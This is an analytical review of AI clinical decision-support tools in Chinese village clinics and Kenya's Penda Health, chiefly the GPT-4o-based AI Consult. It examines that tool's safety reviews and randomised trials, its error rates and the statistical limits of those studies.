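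The problem of unavailable tests may be harder to avoid. In a newspaper report from Guizhou province, Su Bin (2026) describes a village clinic that connected to an "AI doctor" in 2025. A seven-year-old came in with fever, diarrhoea and a headache. The system first asked about allergies, unclean food and contact with people who had colds. When all the answers were no, it advised an ultrasound scan to rule out a blocked bowel, followed by drug options for a digestive problem or a viral cold. If a clinic has no ultrasound machine, the family has to travel for the scan or the doctor skips it. However, the county has connected the data of 252 health institutions, which might reduce the gaps in records that affected Brilliant Doctor.

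### Measured effects on prescribing

*A Health Economic Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence-assisted Prescription Review System* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most relevant measurements, from 21 township health centres and 297 village clinics in a poor county in Anhui province. The software checks each prescription and grades any error as low, moderate or high risk. It suits a short visit better than Brilliant Doctor did because the doctor has to enter the prescription anyway.

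The share of prescriptions classed as irrational fell from 27.7% in March 2023, when the project began, to 24.1% in June. Doctors changed about 90% of the high-risk prescriptions but fewer than 30% of the others. Each review cost 2.40 yuan. The researchers calculate that drug savings more than covered this, but they left out installation costs.

The fall is modest and may not all be due to the software. The study had no comparison group, and respiratory infections, a common reason for unnecessary antibiotics, usually become rarer between March and June. The system also appears to have graded the errors itself, so a doctor could improve the figures by changing the recorded diagnosis to match the drug, without changing the prescription. The high correction rate for serious errors is more encouraging, and suggests that busy rural doctors will act on an alert if the software keeps its strongest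 warnings for a small share of prescriptions.

Cui, Xie and Lü (2024), in a Wuhan University study, used health commission data from a provincial capital to compare changes in prescribing at institutions that adopted a decision support system with changes at other institutions. Doctors with the system prescribed a narrower variety of drugs, and the size of the effect depended on the level of the institution. The researchers regard this as progress because Chinese doctors often prescribe too many drugs at once. However, variety is only a rough measure of quality, and results from a provincial capital may not apply to rural clinics.

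### Chatbots and the first village trial

LLMs may make over-testing worse. In simulated consultations reported by the Australian university UNSW (2025), Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot made the right diagnosis in 77.3% of cases and prescribed a correct drug in 94.3%, doing better than primary care providers in China on both. But it ordered unnecessary laboratory tests in 91.9% of consultations and inappropriate drugs in 57.8%, so it must often have added unsuitable drugs to a correct one. ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, a model from another Chinese company, showed similar patterns. No doctor reviewed the chatbot's decisions in the simulations. A village doctor might have removed the unnecessary tests and drugs, or might have ordered them.

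There is less evidence on whether these systems improve the health of real patients. Jain, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, searched for studies published worldwide up to the end of 2025 and found ten that tested systems with a component learned from data or past cases. Only two of these measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, and neither showed a benefit. They did not appraise rule-based systems, the type tested in the Chinese studies they list.

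A trial in Guizhou could provide better evidence. Lin and Yuan (2026) registered it in August as *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*. It covers all 140 villages of a mountainous county and about 210 village doctors. In half of the villages, doctors get Ant AFu, a health assistant app from Ant Group, and in half of those villages the researchers also encourage residents to use it. Unlike the Pinggu clinicians, these doctors receive training, including on when not to rely on the app, and several weeks of support.

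The researchers will send actors posing as patients to the clinics unannounced, so they do not have to rely on the doctors' own notes. They will score whether the doctor asked about danger signs, examined the patient properly, prescribed unnecessary antibiotics and referred the patient when needed. They will also phone about 1,400 real patients to ask whether they recovered. That is enough patients to detect a sizeable change in recovery but probably too few to detect rare harms. Later, they will withdraw the app from some doctors to see whether any improvement lasts. Ant Group will supply the usage data, but the main outcomes do not depend on those data.

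## AI Consult in Kenya: how it works and what errors reviewers found

In the Pinggu clinics, answering the software's questions took too long, and the short notes that doctors typed instead gave it little information. An LLM can at least read free-text notes without a special form. Penda Health, a private company with 16 outpatient clinics in and around Nairobi, added an LLM-based decision support system called AI Consult to its EMR in February 2024. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer. Clinicians had to ask the first version for advice. Since January 2025, a second version has checked visits in the background and shown a green, yellow or red signal.

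### A button in the medical record

Penda already had a rule-based system for some common conditions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that within a year of the system's introduction, adherence to guidelines at Penda was over 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. But the rules covered only a small part of the problems patients bring to a clinic, and clinical officers still made many mistakes in taking histories, diagnosing and treating.

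In the first version of AI Consult, a clinician clicked a button and chose a comprehensive consultation of several paragraphs, a short summary or a management plan. Penda later added comments on note-taking. The EMR sent the visit's data, without the patient's identity, and Penda's standing instructions to GPT-4o, a general-purpose LLM from OpenAI, and showed the reply in a text box. Penda had not trained the model on Kenyan records or given it the national guidelines.

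### What doctors found in 1,469 visits

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which a clinician had asked for the comprehensive consultation. Penda recruited 30 Kenyan doctors as reviewers. After a half-day workshop and a practice set of records, they compared the clinician's first note, the LLM's reply and the final note, with Kenyan guidelines at hand. Most records had one reviewer, and a random tenth had two.

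The reviewers had safety concerns about 37% of the clinicians' first notes. In 9% of visits, they judged the possible harm to be severe or life-threatening.

The reviewers thought much better of the LLM's advice. It addressed all or most of the problems in the first note in 97% of visits and agreed with local guidelines in 99%. They found hallucinations in 50 replies (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), of which they rated 37 as major safety concerns and 78 as minor.

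Penda's own staff had audited 100 visits soon after the launch and found no harmful advice. If 7.8% of replies were harmful, an audit of that size would find none about once in 3,000 tries, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The staff probably used a stricter definition of harm or looked at a different mix of requests.

### Kinds of error

The LLM made roughly the same kinds of mistakes as the clinicians. The table counts them, and one visit can appear in several rows.

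| Problem | Clinicians' first notes (547 with a safety concern) | LLM replies (115 with harmful advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable drug | 272 (50%) | 54 (47%) |
| Important possible diagnosis left out | 230 (42%) | 37 (32%) |
| Wrong diagnosis | 120 (22%) | 17 (15%) |
| Wrong or unsafe dose | 61 (11%) | 6 (5%) |
| Unsuitable test | 46 (8%) | 3 (3%) |
| Poor fit with culture or setting | 5 (1%) | 3 (3%) |
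| Other | 66 (12%) | 24 (21%) |

Drug errors were the most common. In one visit, the clinician followed a harmful recommendation and prescribed an antibiotic inappropriately.

A missing diagnosis is harder to notice, because everything the LLM wrote may be true. A 28-year-old woman had pain in the lower right of her abdomen, and the LLM did not suggest a pregnancy test. Such pain can come from a pregnancy outside the womb, which can be fatal. In another case, a five-year-old had been snoring and had had a runny nose for a month. The advice focused on sinusitis and did not mention enlarged adenoids.

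Of the 50 hallucinations, 14 involved abbreviations or drug names. Penda's clinicians write "FGC" for "fair general condition", which the LLM expanded to "female genital circumcision". Eight replies contradicted the note. One stated that the patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinician had recorded nothing about hydration. This is more worrying than a misread abbreviation, because it reports a gap in the examination as a normal finding. In another eight replies, the LLM misinterpreted a measurement. For example, it flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although lower readings are expected at Nairobi's altitude of about 1,800 metres. The reviewers' comments on the remaining 20 were too vague to classify.

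Some of AI Consult's advice did not suit Kenya. Agweyu and colleagues mention recommendations for tests that the clinics did not have and drugs that were not on local lists. For *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) interviewed Penda's staff about the same version, who said it could mistake a local brand of cough syrup for an antibiotic. Clinicians also said that its advice on fluids for dehydration and drugs for diabetes sometimes differed from the Kenyan protocol.

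Penda's instructions to AI Consult could cause errors. In one visit, the advice reflected the wording of the instructions more than the patient's needs. Adding a warning to them could therefore prevent one mistake but lead to unnecessary advice for other patients.

### How 99% agreement can coexist with 7.8% harm

The reviewers judged whether each reply as a whole agreed with guidelines, and the 99% includes replies that only "mostly" agreed. One bad recommendation was enough for a reply to count as harmful. The reviewers found that only 14 replies did not agree with guidelines, so they must have rated at least 101 of the 115 harmful replies as agreeing or mostly agreeing.

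The length of the replies makes this likely. Suppose, hypothetically, that a reply contains ten recommendations, each with an independent 0.8% chance of being harmful. The chance that all ten are safe is 0.992 to the tenth power, or about 92%. About 8% of replies would then contain something harmful, even though more than 99% of the individual recommendations were safe.

Which treatment guideline applies also depends on the diagnosis. Advice for the snoring child could follow the sinusitis guideline exactly and still miss the cause of the snoring. A health ministry that chose a tool because it agreed with guidelines would therefore know little about how often the tool gives harmful advice.

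The 7.8% figure is uncertain. One reviewer raised 10 of the 37 major concerns, and when the researchers re-examined the major cases, they considered many to be judgement calls. In most of these cases, the LLM had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the clinician's note, rather than recommending something harmful of its own.

### Good advice ignored, bad advice kept

In 917 visits (62%), clinicians changed nothing in response to the advice. They made minor changes in 358 visits and major ones in 194, mostly to the treatment plan. One clinician had assessed a child for a cough and abdominal pain. The LLM flagged the child's long-standing soiling as a possible sign of constipation. The clinician then examined the child again and added laxatives, advice on diet and a toilet routine.

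Of the 552 visits with changes, 67 (12.1%) had a risk in the first note that the advice fully removed, and 51 (9.2%) had one that it partly removed, for a total of 118 visits (21%). The paper's abstract wrongly describes all 118 as "fully mitigated" and gives their share as 12.1%, which is the percentage for the 67 alone.

Harmful advice also reached the final note in 67 visits, fully in 25 and partly in 42. The tool reduced a risk in 118 visits, also counting partial cases. In another 362 visits, the clinician kept a risky plan even though the LLM had given helpful advice.

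Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. This could be automation bias. A simpler explanation may be that following good advice usually means changing the plan, while some harmful advice endorses what the clinician has already written, so she "follows" it by doing nothing. In that case, some of the 67 harmful plans would have gone ahead without the tool, though it still failed to catch them.

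Penda's quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports for the visits with harmful advice and found no patient who was worse off as a result. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who went to another clinic or never answered the phone could easily be missing from both.

### Why clinicians asked for advice, or didn't

Clinicians seemed happy with AI Consult. Obong'o and colleagues analysed logs from 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024, along with interviews and discussions with 42 staff. The share of visits in which clinicians used the tool rose from 4% to 47% over that period. Clinicians rated 31% of the replies, and 99.5% of those ratings were a thumbs-up. However, the reviewers found harmful advice in 7.8% of the replies they read, so a thumbs-up is weak evidence that a reply was safe.

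Clinicians preferred the short summary, which made up 61% of requests. By September, they chose the comprehensive consultation alone in only 9% of cases, so the safety review covers a type of reply that few of them were reading. A summary has fewer recommendations that could be wrong, but also less room for a diagnosis the clinician has overlooked.

Some clinicians used the tool only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when a case looked familiar. Obong'o and colleagues see a risk of overconfidence, since a clinician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to click the button. Several clinicians had feared at first that the software would replace them, though training and support from colleagues helped. Slow or broken internet connections were a frequent complaint.

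Nine staff thought the tool could lengthen consultations, while 13 said it saved them the time of asking colleagues for a second opinion. A nurse who works alone in a rural clinic has no colleague nearby to ask, so she might use such a tool more, but she would also have nobody to check with when its advice looked odd.

### The background version

Penda rebuilt AI Consult so that clinicians no longer had to request advice. When a clinician finishes entering the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or drugs and moves on, the EMR sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o. The model's instructions now include a summary of relevant guidelines, a description of Penda's clinics and examples of what should get each colour. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action in under three seconds on average.

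Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they can still keep their original plan.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. At first, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Penda also adjusted the threshold for a red alert. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, still trigger one, but Penda relaxed the standard for medical histories because clinicians would otherwise have had to change how they worked too drastically. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, since models that reason for longer might reply after the clinician has moved on.

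### A red alert for a toddler with diarrhoea

Korom and colleagues reproduce the record of a 17-month-old child who had been vomiting the day before and now had diarrhoea.

1. The clinician enters a weight of 11.5 kg and a normal temperature. She notes several watery stools since the morning, no signs of dehydration and that the child is breastfeeding well.
2. The laboratory examines a stool sample and finds mucus but no blood or parasites.
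3. The clinician diagnoses gastroenteritis. She prescribes oral rehydration salts, zinc and five days of metronidazole, a drug against certain bacteria and parasites.
4. A red window opens. It explains that metronidazole is not indicated for uncomplicated gastroenteritis when no parasite has turned up. It recommends stopping the drug, continuing with the salts and zinc, and teaching the mother the signs of dehydration.
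5. The clinician deletes the metronidazole. She also specifies 115 ml of rehydration solution after every loose stool, which is 10 ml per kilogram of the child's weight, and advises the mother to keep breastfeeding.

The check runs again after a change like this and would probably turn yellow or green. The LLM had connected a prescription with a stool result and a free-text note, though no one had written a rule for that combination.

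Another example in the paper shows a limit of the alerts. A child of two and a half had been vomiting, and the clinician diagnosed acute bacterial tonsillitis. A red alert flagged anaemia on a blood test, and the clinician added iron deficiency to the diagnoses. But the alert did not flag the tonsillitis diagnosis, although the child had no fever and had tested negative for the bacterium that most often causes it. A clinician who has dealt with an alert like this could easily assume the rest of the plan is fine.

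### Nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics

Korom and colleagues studied the new version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In each of 15 Nairobi clinics, Penda randomly assigned half of the clinicians to AI Consult. For the others, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. The final groups had 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but the visits in its two groups add up to 39,579.

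A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. From March onwards, diagnostic errors were 16% less common with AI Consult (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% less common (7% to 18%). According to the paper, the tool avoided one diagnostic error for about every 18 visits and one treatment error for about every 14. Together, these figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from 57% to 49%.

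Those starting rates are very high. *AI-based clinical support in the real world*, a commentary from the University of California, San Francisco, suggests that they and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the results. This is a good reason to doubt the study's projection that AI Consult would prevent 29,000 treatment errors a year at Penda, because some of these errors may be trivial, but it is less of a problem for the percentage reductions.

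The doctors also often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether there was a treatment error scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this would tend to hide a real effect rather than create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the reviewing doctors saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without. The largest improvement, 32%, was in history-taking, where fuller notes alone could raise the score. The fall in unsuitable prescriptions is more convincing, because prescriptions are recorded however long the note is.

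The researchers also had two of OpenAI's models rate the notes. The models' ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians who get feedback from an LLM may learn to write notes that another LLM will rate highly.

The colours were a rough guide to the doctors' ratings of treatment. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red and 34% where it was green. The 34% suggests that either the doctors were strict or many of the green results were wrong. For tests, the error rate did not differ detectably by colour.

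OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and selected the doctors. Seven of the 18 authors work at OpenAI, and ten work for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much this could have affected the results, but the people who chose the measure of success had an interest in a good score. The analysis code is public, but the patient data are not. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, whose comments on the paper are acknowledged in it, told TIME that the field needs many more studies of this kind.

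The study found no clear benefit for patients. In follow-up calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those whose clinicians did not have it. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call. A separate randomised trial was set up to measure patients' outcomes properly.

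Patients' behaviour may also discourage better prescribing. Those who received unsuitable drugs were less likely to seek care elsewhere (8%) than those who received only suitable ones (12%). Korom and colleagues think some patients judged the visit by whether they got the medicine they expected.

### Coaching, rankings and missed alerts

In the first month, clinicians had training but little further encouragement. Treatment errors were only 4% less common with AI Consult, and the confidence interval included no effect. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as colleagues who could not see the alerts.

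Penda then appointed an experienced user in each clinic to coach colleagues. It also told clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the other group. Korom and colleagues attribute much of this improvement to the coaching and feedback. However, Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable, and the study cannot separate the two effects.

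Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that started with a red alert also fell, from 45% to 35%. These clinicians may have learned to avoid some mistakes, or at least how to write notes that don't trigger alerts.

Some alerts are wrong, so ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts would give a worse score to a clinician who was right to ignore one. In the later trial by Agweyu and colleagues, experts reviewed 1,000 replies linked to red alerts and rated 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

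Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the 2025 study, and Penda's quality team concluded that the advice had not actively caused harm in any of them. One patient died in each group. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The software generated several red alerts in the background but did not display them. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen whose clinician did have the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not always appear reliably that early in the study, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In three other cases, the tool missed problems, including a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. The 12 reports came from almost 40,000 visits and probably reflect only part of what went wrong.

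All 36 clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care, but 21 others did not answer. Respondents also complained of too many alerts, changing recommendations and red warnings for injections they considered justified. Njeri, a Penda clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong.

### What AI Consult would need in a rural clinic

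Penda's clinics are urban, with laboratories and pharmacies on site. The company's own technical and quality teams adapted the instructions to the tests and drugs available there. A rural health post would need different instructions, and someone to update them when supplies change.

The background version also depends on a steady connection. In the 2025 study, it produced 155,450 replies for 20,589 visits, about 7.5 per visit. It also requires clinicians to type their notes while the patient is still in the room. Even at Penda, some had been writing them up later, when the patient might already have collected the drugs.

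The median visit took 16.4 minutes for clinicians with the tool and 13.0 minutes for those without it. That difference would add about 43 minutes a day for a health worker who sees 12.5 patients, the African average, and about four hours for a nurse who sees 70.

In the safety review, a reply from the first version cost about half a US cent, not counting software development, equipment or monitoring. A rural programme would probably spend far more on computers, internet access and coaching than on the model.

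The software also cannot make up for an examination that nobody did or recorded. In three of the 12 safety reports, Penda's team concluded that AI Consult could not have helped, because the clinician had not entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

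## AI Consult in Kenya: the randomised trial

Korom and colleagues found fewer errors in the notes but no clear benefit for patients in their study of AI Consult, which ended on 18 April 2025. Four days later, a separate team began a trial at Penda Health to measure whether patients did better with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Patients did about as well with the tool as without it. A modest benefit is still possible, and the trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

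### Who took part and what counted as failure

The team randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 urban clinics, 52 to the background version of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to the same EMR with the tool switched off. From 22 April to 16 July 2025, research assistants enrolled 9,691 patients. They excluded patients who came for vaccinations or other planned visits, or who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, so the results may not apply to the sickest patients.

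Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. "Treatment failure" included returning with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two Kenyan family physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event, and a third decided if they disagreed. This broad measure captures more events, but it counts a return visit for a persistent cough the same as a death. The team chose it before seeing the results. PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), a summary of the plan from the month before enrolment, already lists return visits and emergency care as the main targets.

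The main analysis covers 9,347 patients. It leaves out 90 patients the team lost track of and 254 who saw more than one clinical officer in the same group. Before counting enrolment, the team had also excluded 306 patients seen by clinicians from both groups and 570 whose clinician had not agreed to take part. Agweyu and colleagues call this an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally keeps everyone in the group they were assigned to. Their analysis does not fully fit that term, but the 254 exclusions were split almost equally between the two groups.

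OpenAI had less influence on this trial than on the earlier study. The Gates Foundation paid for it, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design or analysis. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

### How the raw and adjusted results came to disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. These counts give an odds ratio of (102/4,591) ÷ (94/4,560), or 1.08, slightly higher odds of failure with the tool. But the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which suggests lower odds with the tool.

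The likely explanation is that the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. Korom and colleagues had randomised clinicians within each clinic because Penda's clinics serve different populations. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians in blocks of four, six or eight and do not mention balancing the groups within clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Umoja 1, the numbers were 310 and 723. If Zimmerman's patients were more likely to return with unresolved symptoms whichever clinician they saw, the raw failure rates would make the tool look worse than it is.

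The table below uses the real patient numbers from these two clinics with invented numbers of failures.

| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umoja 1 | 9 of 723 (1.2%) | 3 of 310 (1.0%) | 0.78 |
| Zimmerman | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 33 of 1,088 (3.0%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 25 of 1,124 (2.2%) | 36 of 1,398 (2.6%) | 1.16 |

Patients do better with the tool in each clinic, but they seem to do worse with it when the clinics' results are combined. This is because 78% of patients with the tool attended the clinic where failure is common, compared with 36% of patients without it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

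The trial's statistical model lets the underlying failure rate vary by clinic and clinician, so it mostly compares patients within the same clinic. This makes the adjusted ratio the better estimate. The model's estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than it sounds, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average and each clinic had only about 12 failures.

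Agweyu and colleagues express the result as five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. When they also adjusted for age, sex, diagnosis, time of visit and the clinician's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72 (0.50 to 1.03).

Public accounts of the trial reported different parts of this result. A radio report, WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians*, describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although there were eight more failures with the tool than without it. A press release, University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives the raw rates but not the adjusted estimate, which leans towards fewer failures with the tool.

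Exposure to AI Consult in the comparison group could also have diluted a real benefit. The trial used a different randomisation scheme from the earlier study, so some clinicians in the comparison group had presumably been using AI Consult until the week before and may have remembered what they had learned from it. Clinicians in the two groups worked in the same buildings and could discuss patients with each other. An error in the EMR also briefly gave some of the comparison group access to the tool, affecting 45 visits.

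### Better notes but similar prescriptions

The expert panel read the notes from 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times as high for completeness (1.24 to 2.27).

These differences are clear, but the EMR let clinicians copy parts of the LLM's suggestions into their notes. Copied text can raise a note's rating even if the clinician did nothing differently for the patient. Ratings of notes are therefore not enough to support the university's headline that the tool "improved clinician decisions".

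The tool made little difference to which drugs patients received, an outcome that copying text does not change. Among patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C, clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% with the tool and 79% without it. They correctly gave or withheld antibiotics for 42% of these patients with the tool and 46% without it (adjusted odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the habit of giving antibiotics for fever is deeply ingrained, and note that this comparison included only 315 patients.

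The ePOCT+ clinics, where antibiotic prescribing fell sharply, also had CRP tests. AI Consult could flag a prescription, but it provided no new test result to reassure a clinician nervous about withholding antibiotics.

Antibiotics cost slightly less per patient with the tool (US$3.71) than without it (US$3.85). The adjusted saving was 15 cents (4 to 25), while running the LLM cost 4 cents per patient. Clinicians may have chosen cheaper antibiotics. However, the researchers decided on this analysis after the trial, looked at several types of drug and did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the saving could be a chance finding. The 4 cents excludes most of the cost of such a system. Agweyu and colleagues quote up to US$500 a month just to host a demonstration copy for outside testers.

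The trial found no detectable difference in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure, or in the diagnosis and referral of malnourished children. Clinicians with the tool classified fewer patients as being at risk of type 2 diabetes, 50% compared with 54%. The researchers suggest that the LLM led clinicians to classify some at-risk patients as having established diabetes instead. But clinicians diagnosed diabetes in 32 patients with the tool and 33 without it, which gives little support to this explanation. Chance, or a difference in how clinicians recorded risk factors, seems at least as likely.

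Patients in both groups were equally satisfied. The median visit took 11 minutes in both, although visits with the tool tended to be slightly longer. This is more encouraging for busy clinics than the three extra minutes in the earlier study.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. The experts rated 494 as definitely safe and appropriate, 424 as mostly so and 40 as neutral. They considered 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate and 11 clearly so, a total of 4.2%. They then judged whether the clinician had followed the advice and whether that decision was justified.

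| Clinician's response | Visits | Advice rated unsafe to some degree | Decision justified | Decision not justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 195 (19.5%) | 9 | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 573 (57.3%) | 16 | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 232 (23.2%) | 17 | 18 | 214 |
| All | 1,000 | 42 | 284 (28.4%) | 716 (71.6%) |

In 487 of the 716 visits behind the 71.6% figure, the clinician had followed part of the advice, so the figure is not the share of alerts that clinicians wrongly overrode. For example, if an alert recommends stopping a drug, testing the urine and measuring the blood pressure again, a clinician who does everything except the urine test has followed it partly, and may have dealt with the most dangerous problem. The panel disapproved of 85% of partial responses. Complete overrides that the panel considered unjustified made up 21.4% of the visits.

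Clinicians were more likely to disregard unsafe recommendations than safe ones. They did not follow 17 of the 42 unsafe recommendations (40%), compared with 206 of the 918 that the panel rated as safe (22%), but they followed about a fifth of each kind in full. Counting partial responses, 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations had some influence on care.

Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians using the first version of AI Consult acted on 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. In the trial, clinicians who received red alerts acted at least partly on 78% of the safe advice and 60% of the unsafe advice. The redesign may have helped, because a window that the clinician must acknowledge is harder to ignore than a long reply in a text box. But the studies used different definitions of harm and of following advice, and the trial's reviewers looked only at red alerts. For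 the same reasons, the fall in unsafe advice from 7.8% to 4.2% does not establish that the newer version is safer.

The ratings of clinicians' decisions may largely repeat the ratings of the advice. Where clinicians followed the advice fully, the panel approved of 180 decisions and had rated 180 of the recommendations safe. Where they did not follow it, the panel approved of 18 decisions and had rated 17 of the recommendations unsafe. These are totals, so the individual cases may not match, but they are consistent with the panel approving of an override mainly when the advice was bad. If so, the panel could easily have disapproved of a clinician's decision to ignore generally sound advice for a good reason specific to the patient.

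The notes may not record why a clinician left an alert unresolved. A mother may have refused a blood test because of the price, or the clinician may have examined something without writing it down. Korom and colleagues list three explanations for an unresolved red alert: the clinician did not see it, did not read it or decided against it. Only the last is a considered override. Each calls for a different remedy, since better software can fix an alert that does not appear but won't persuade a clinician who disagrees with it.

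The review cannot measure automation bias either, because that would require knowing what each clinician would have done without the advice. It also does not cover problems that AI Consult marked green. It does not link overrides to what happened to patients, so the 214 unjustified overrides might have led to many treatment failures or none.

### How many patients would be enough?

Before a trial, researchers calculate how many patients they need to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For two groups with failure rates p₁ and p₂, a standard formula for the number of patients in each group is

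n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The difference between the rates is squared, so detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many patients.

Agweyu and colleagues planned to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. In the sample-size formula, the top of the fraction is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0295, and the bottom is 0.01², or 0.0001. Dividing gives 295, and multiplying by 7.84 gives about 2,300 patients per group, or 4,600 in total. The team's design effect of 1.5, which allows for randomisation by clinician, raises the total to about 6,900. Allowing for the loss of 10% of patients raises it to 7,700, so the team's target of 9,000 left some margin.

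The next table applies the same formula to smaller effects, before any allowance for lost patients.

| Outcome and assumed effect | Without the tool | With the tool | Total patients, no clustering | Total with a design effect of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure, as planned | 2.0% | 1.0% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
| Treatment failure, adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 | 2.0% | 1.55% | 27,000 | 40,000 |
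| Treatment failure, raw rates | 2.0% | 2.2% | 161,000 | 242,000 |
| Death or hospital admission, a quarter fewer | 0.4% | 0.3% | 109,000 | 164,000 |

Even if the tool really reduced failures from 2.0% to 1.55%, a trial the size of the one in Penda's clinics would have had only about a one in four chance of finding a statistically significant reduction.

The treatment failure rate in the comparison group was 2.0%, matching the 2% Agweyu and colleagues had planned for, although they attribute the limited precision partly to a lower event rate than expected. Their plan was optimistic in assuming that the software would halve treatment failure, because many patients at these clinics have illnesses that get better by themselves, as co-author Alastair Denniston told the University of Birmingham.

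The paper's figure of more than 100,000 patients applies to rare events such as death and hospital admission. After the trial's safety board first met, PATH paid two outside academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson, to work out how large the trial would have to be to show a reduction in serious adverse events. Their simulations led to the figure, and the researchers and other parties involved decided not to extend the trial. The number is so high because, at a starting rate of 0.4% (last row of the table), even a fall of a quarter is only one patient in 1,000.

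Bilal Mateen, another author and PATH's chief AI officer, gave WEMU a figure of about 139,000, which the station presents as the trial size needed to study treatment failures. The University of Birmingham links the figure of 100,000 to hospitalisation and death, which fits the arithmetic better. A trial of 40,000 might be enough for treatment failures if the adjusted estimate is right.

### Why "no safety signal" is weaker than "safe"

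The trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, of which 27 were hospital admissions and six were deaths. Independent reviewers found that the tool caused none of them. In a later comparison, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it had died or been admitted to hospital. The abstract concludes that LLM assistance "was safe", and the University of Birmingham repeats the word. In the discussion, however, Agweyu and colleagues warn, more accurately, that the absence of observed differences is not evidence of equivalent safety.

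The adjusted odds ratio for death or admission was 0.77, based on 14 and 17 events in the two groups, with an interval from 0.30 to 1.94. The tool might therefore have cut the odds by as much as 70% or nearly doubled them.

Missing patients matter more when events are this rare. The team lost track of 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other. If one in ten of these patients had died or been hospitalised, that would add about six events to the first group and three to the second, bringing both totals to 20.

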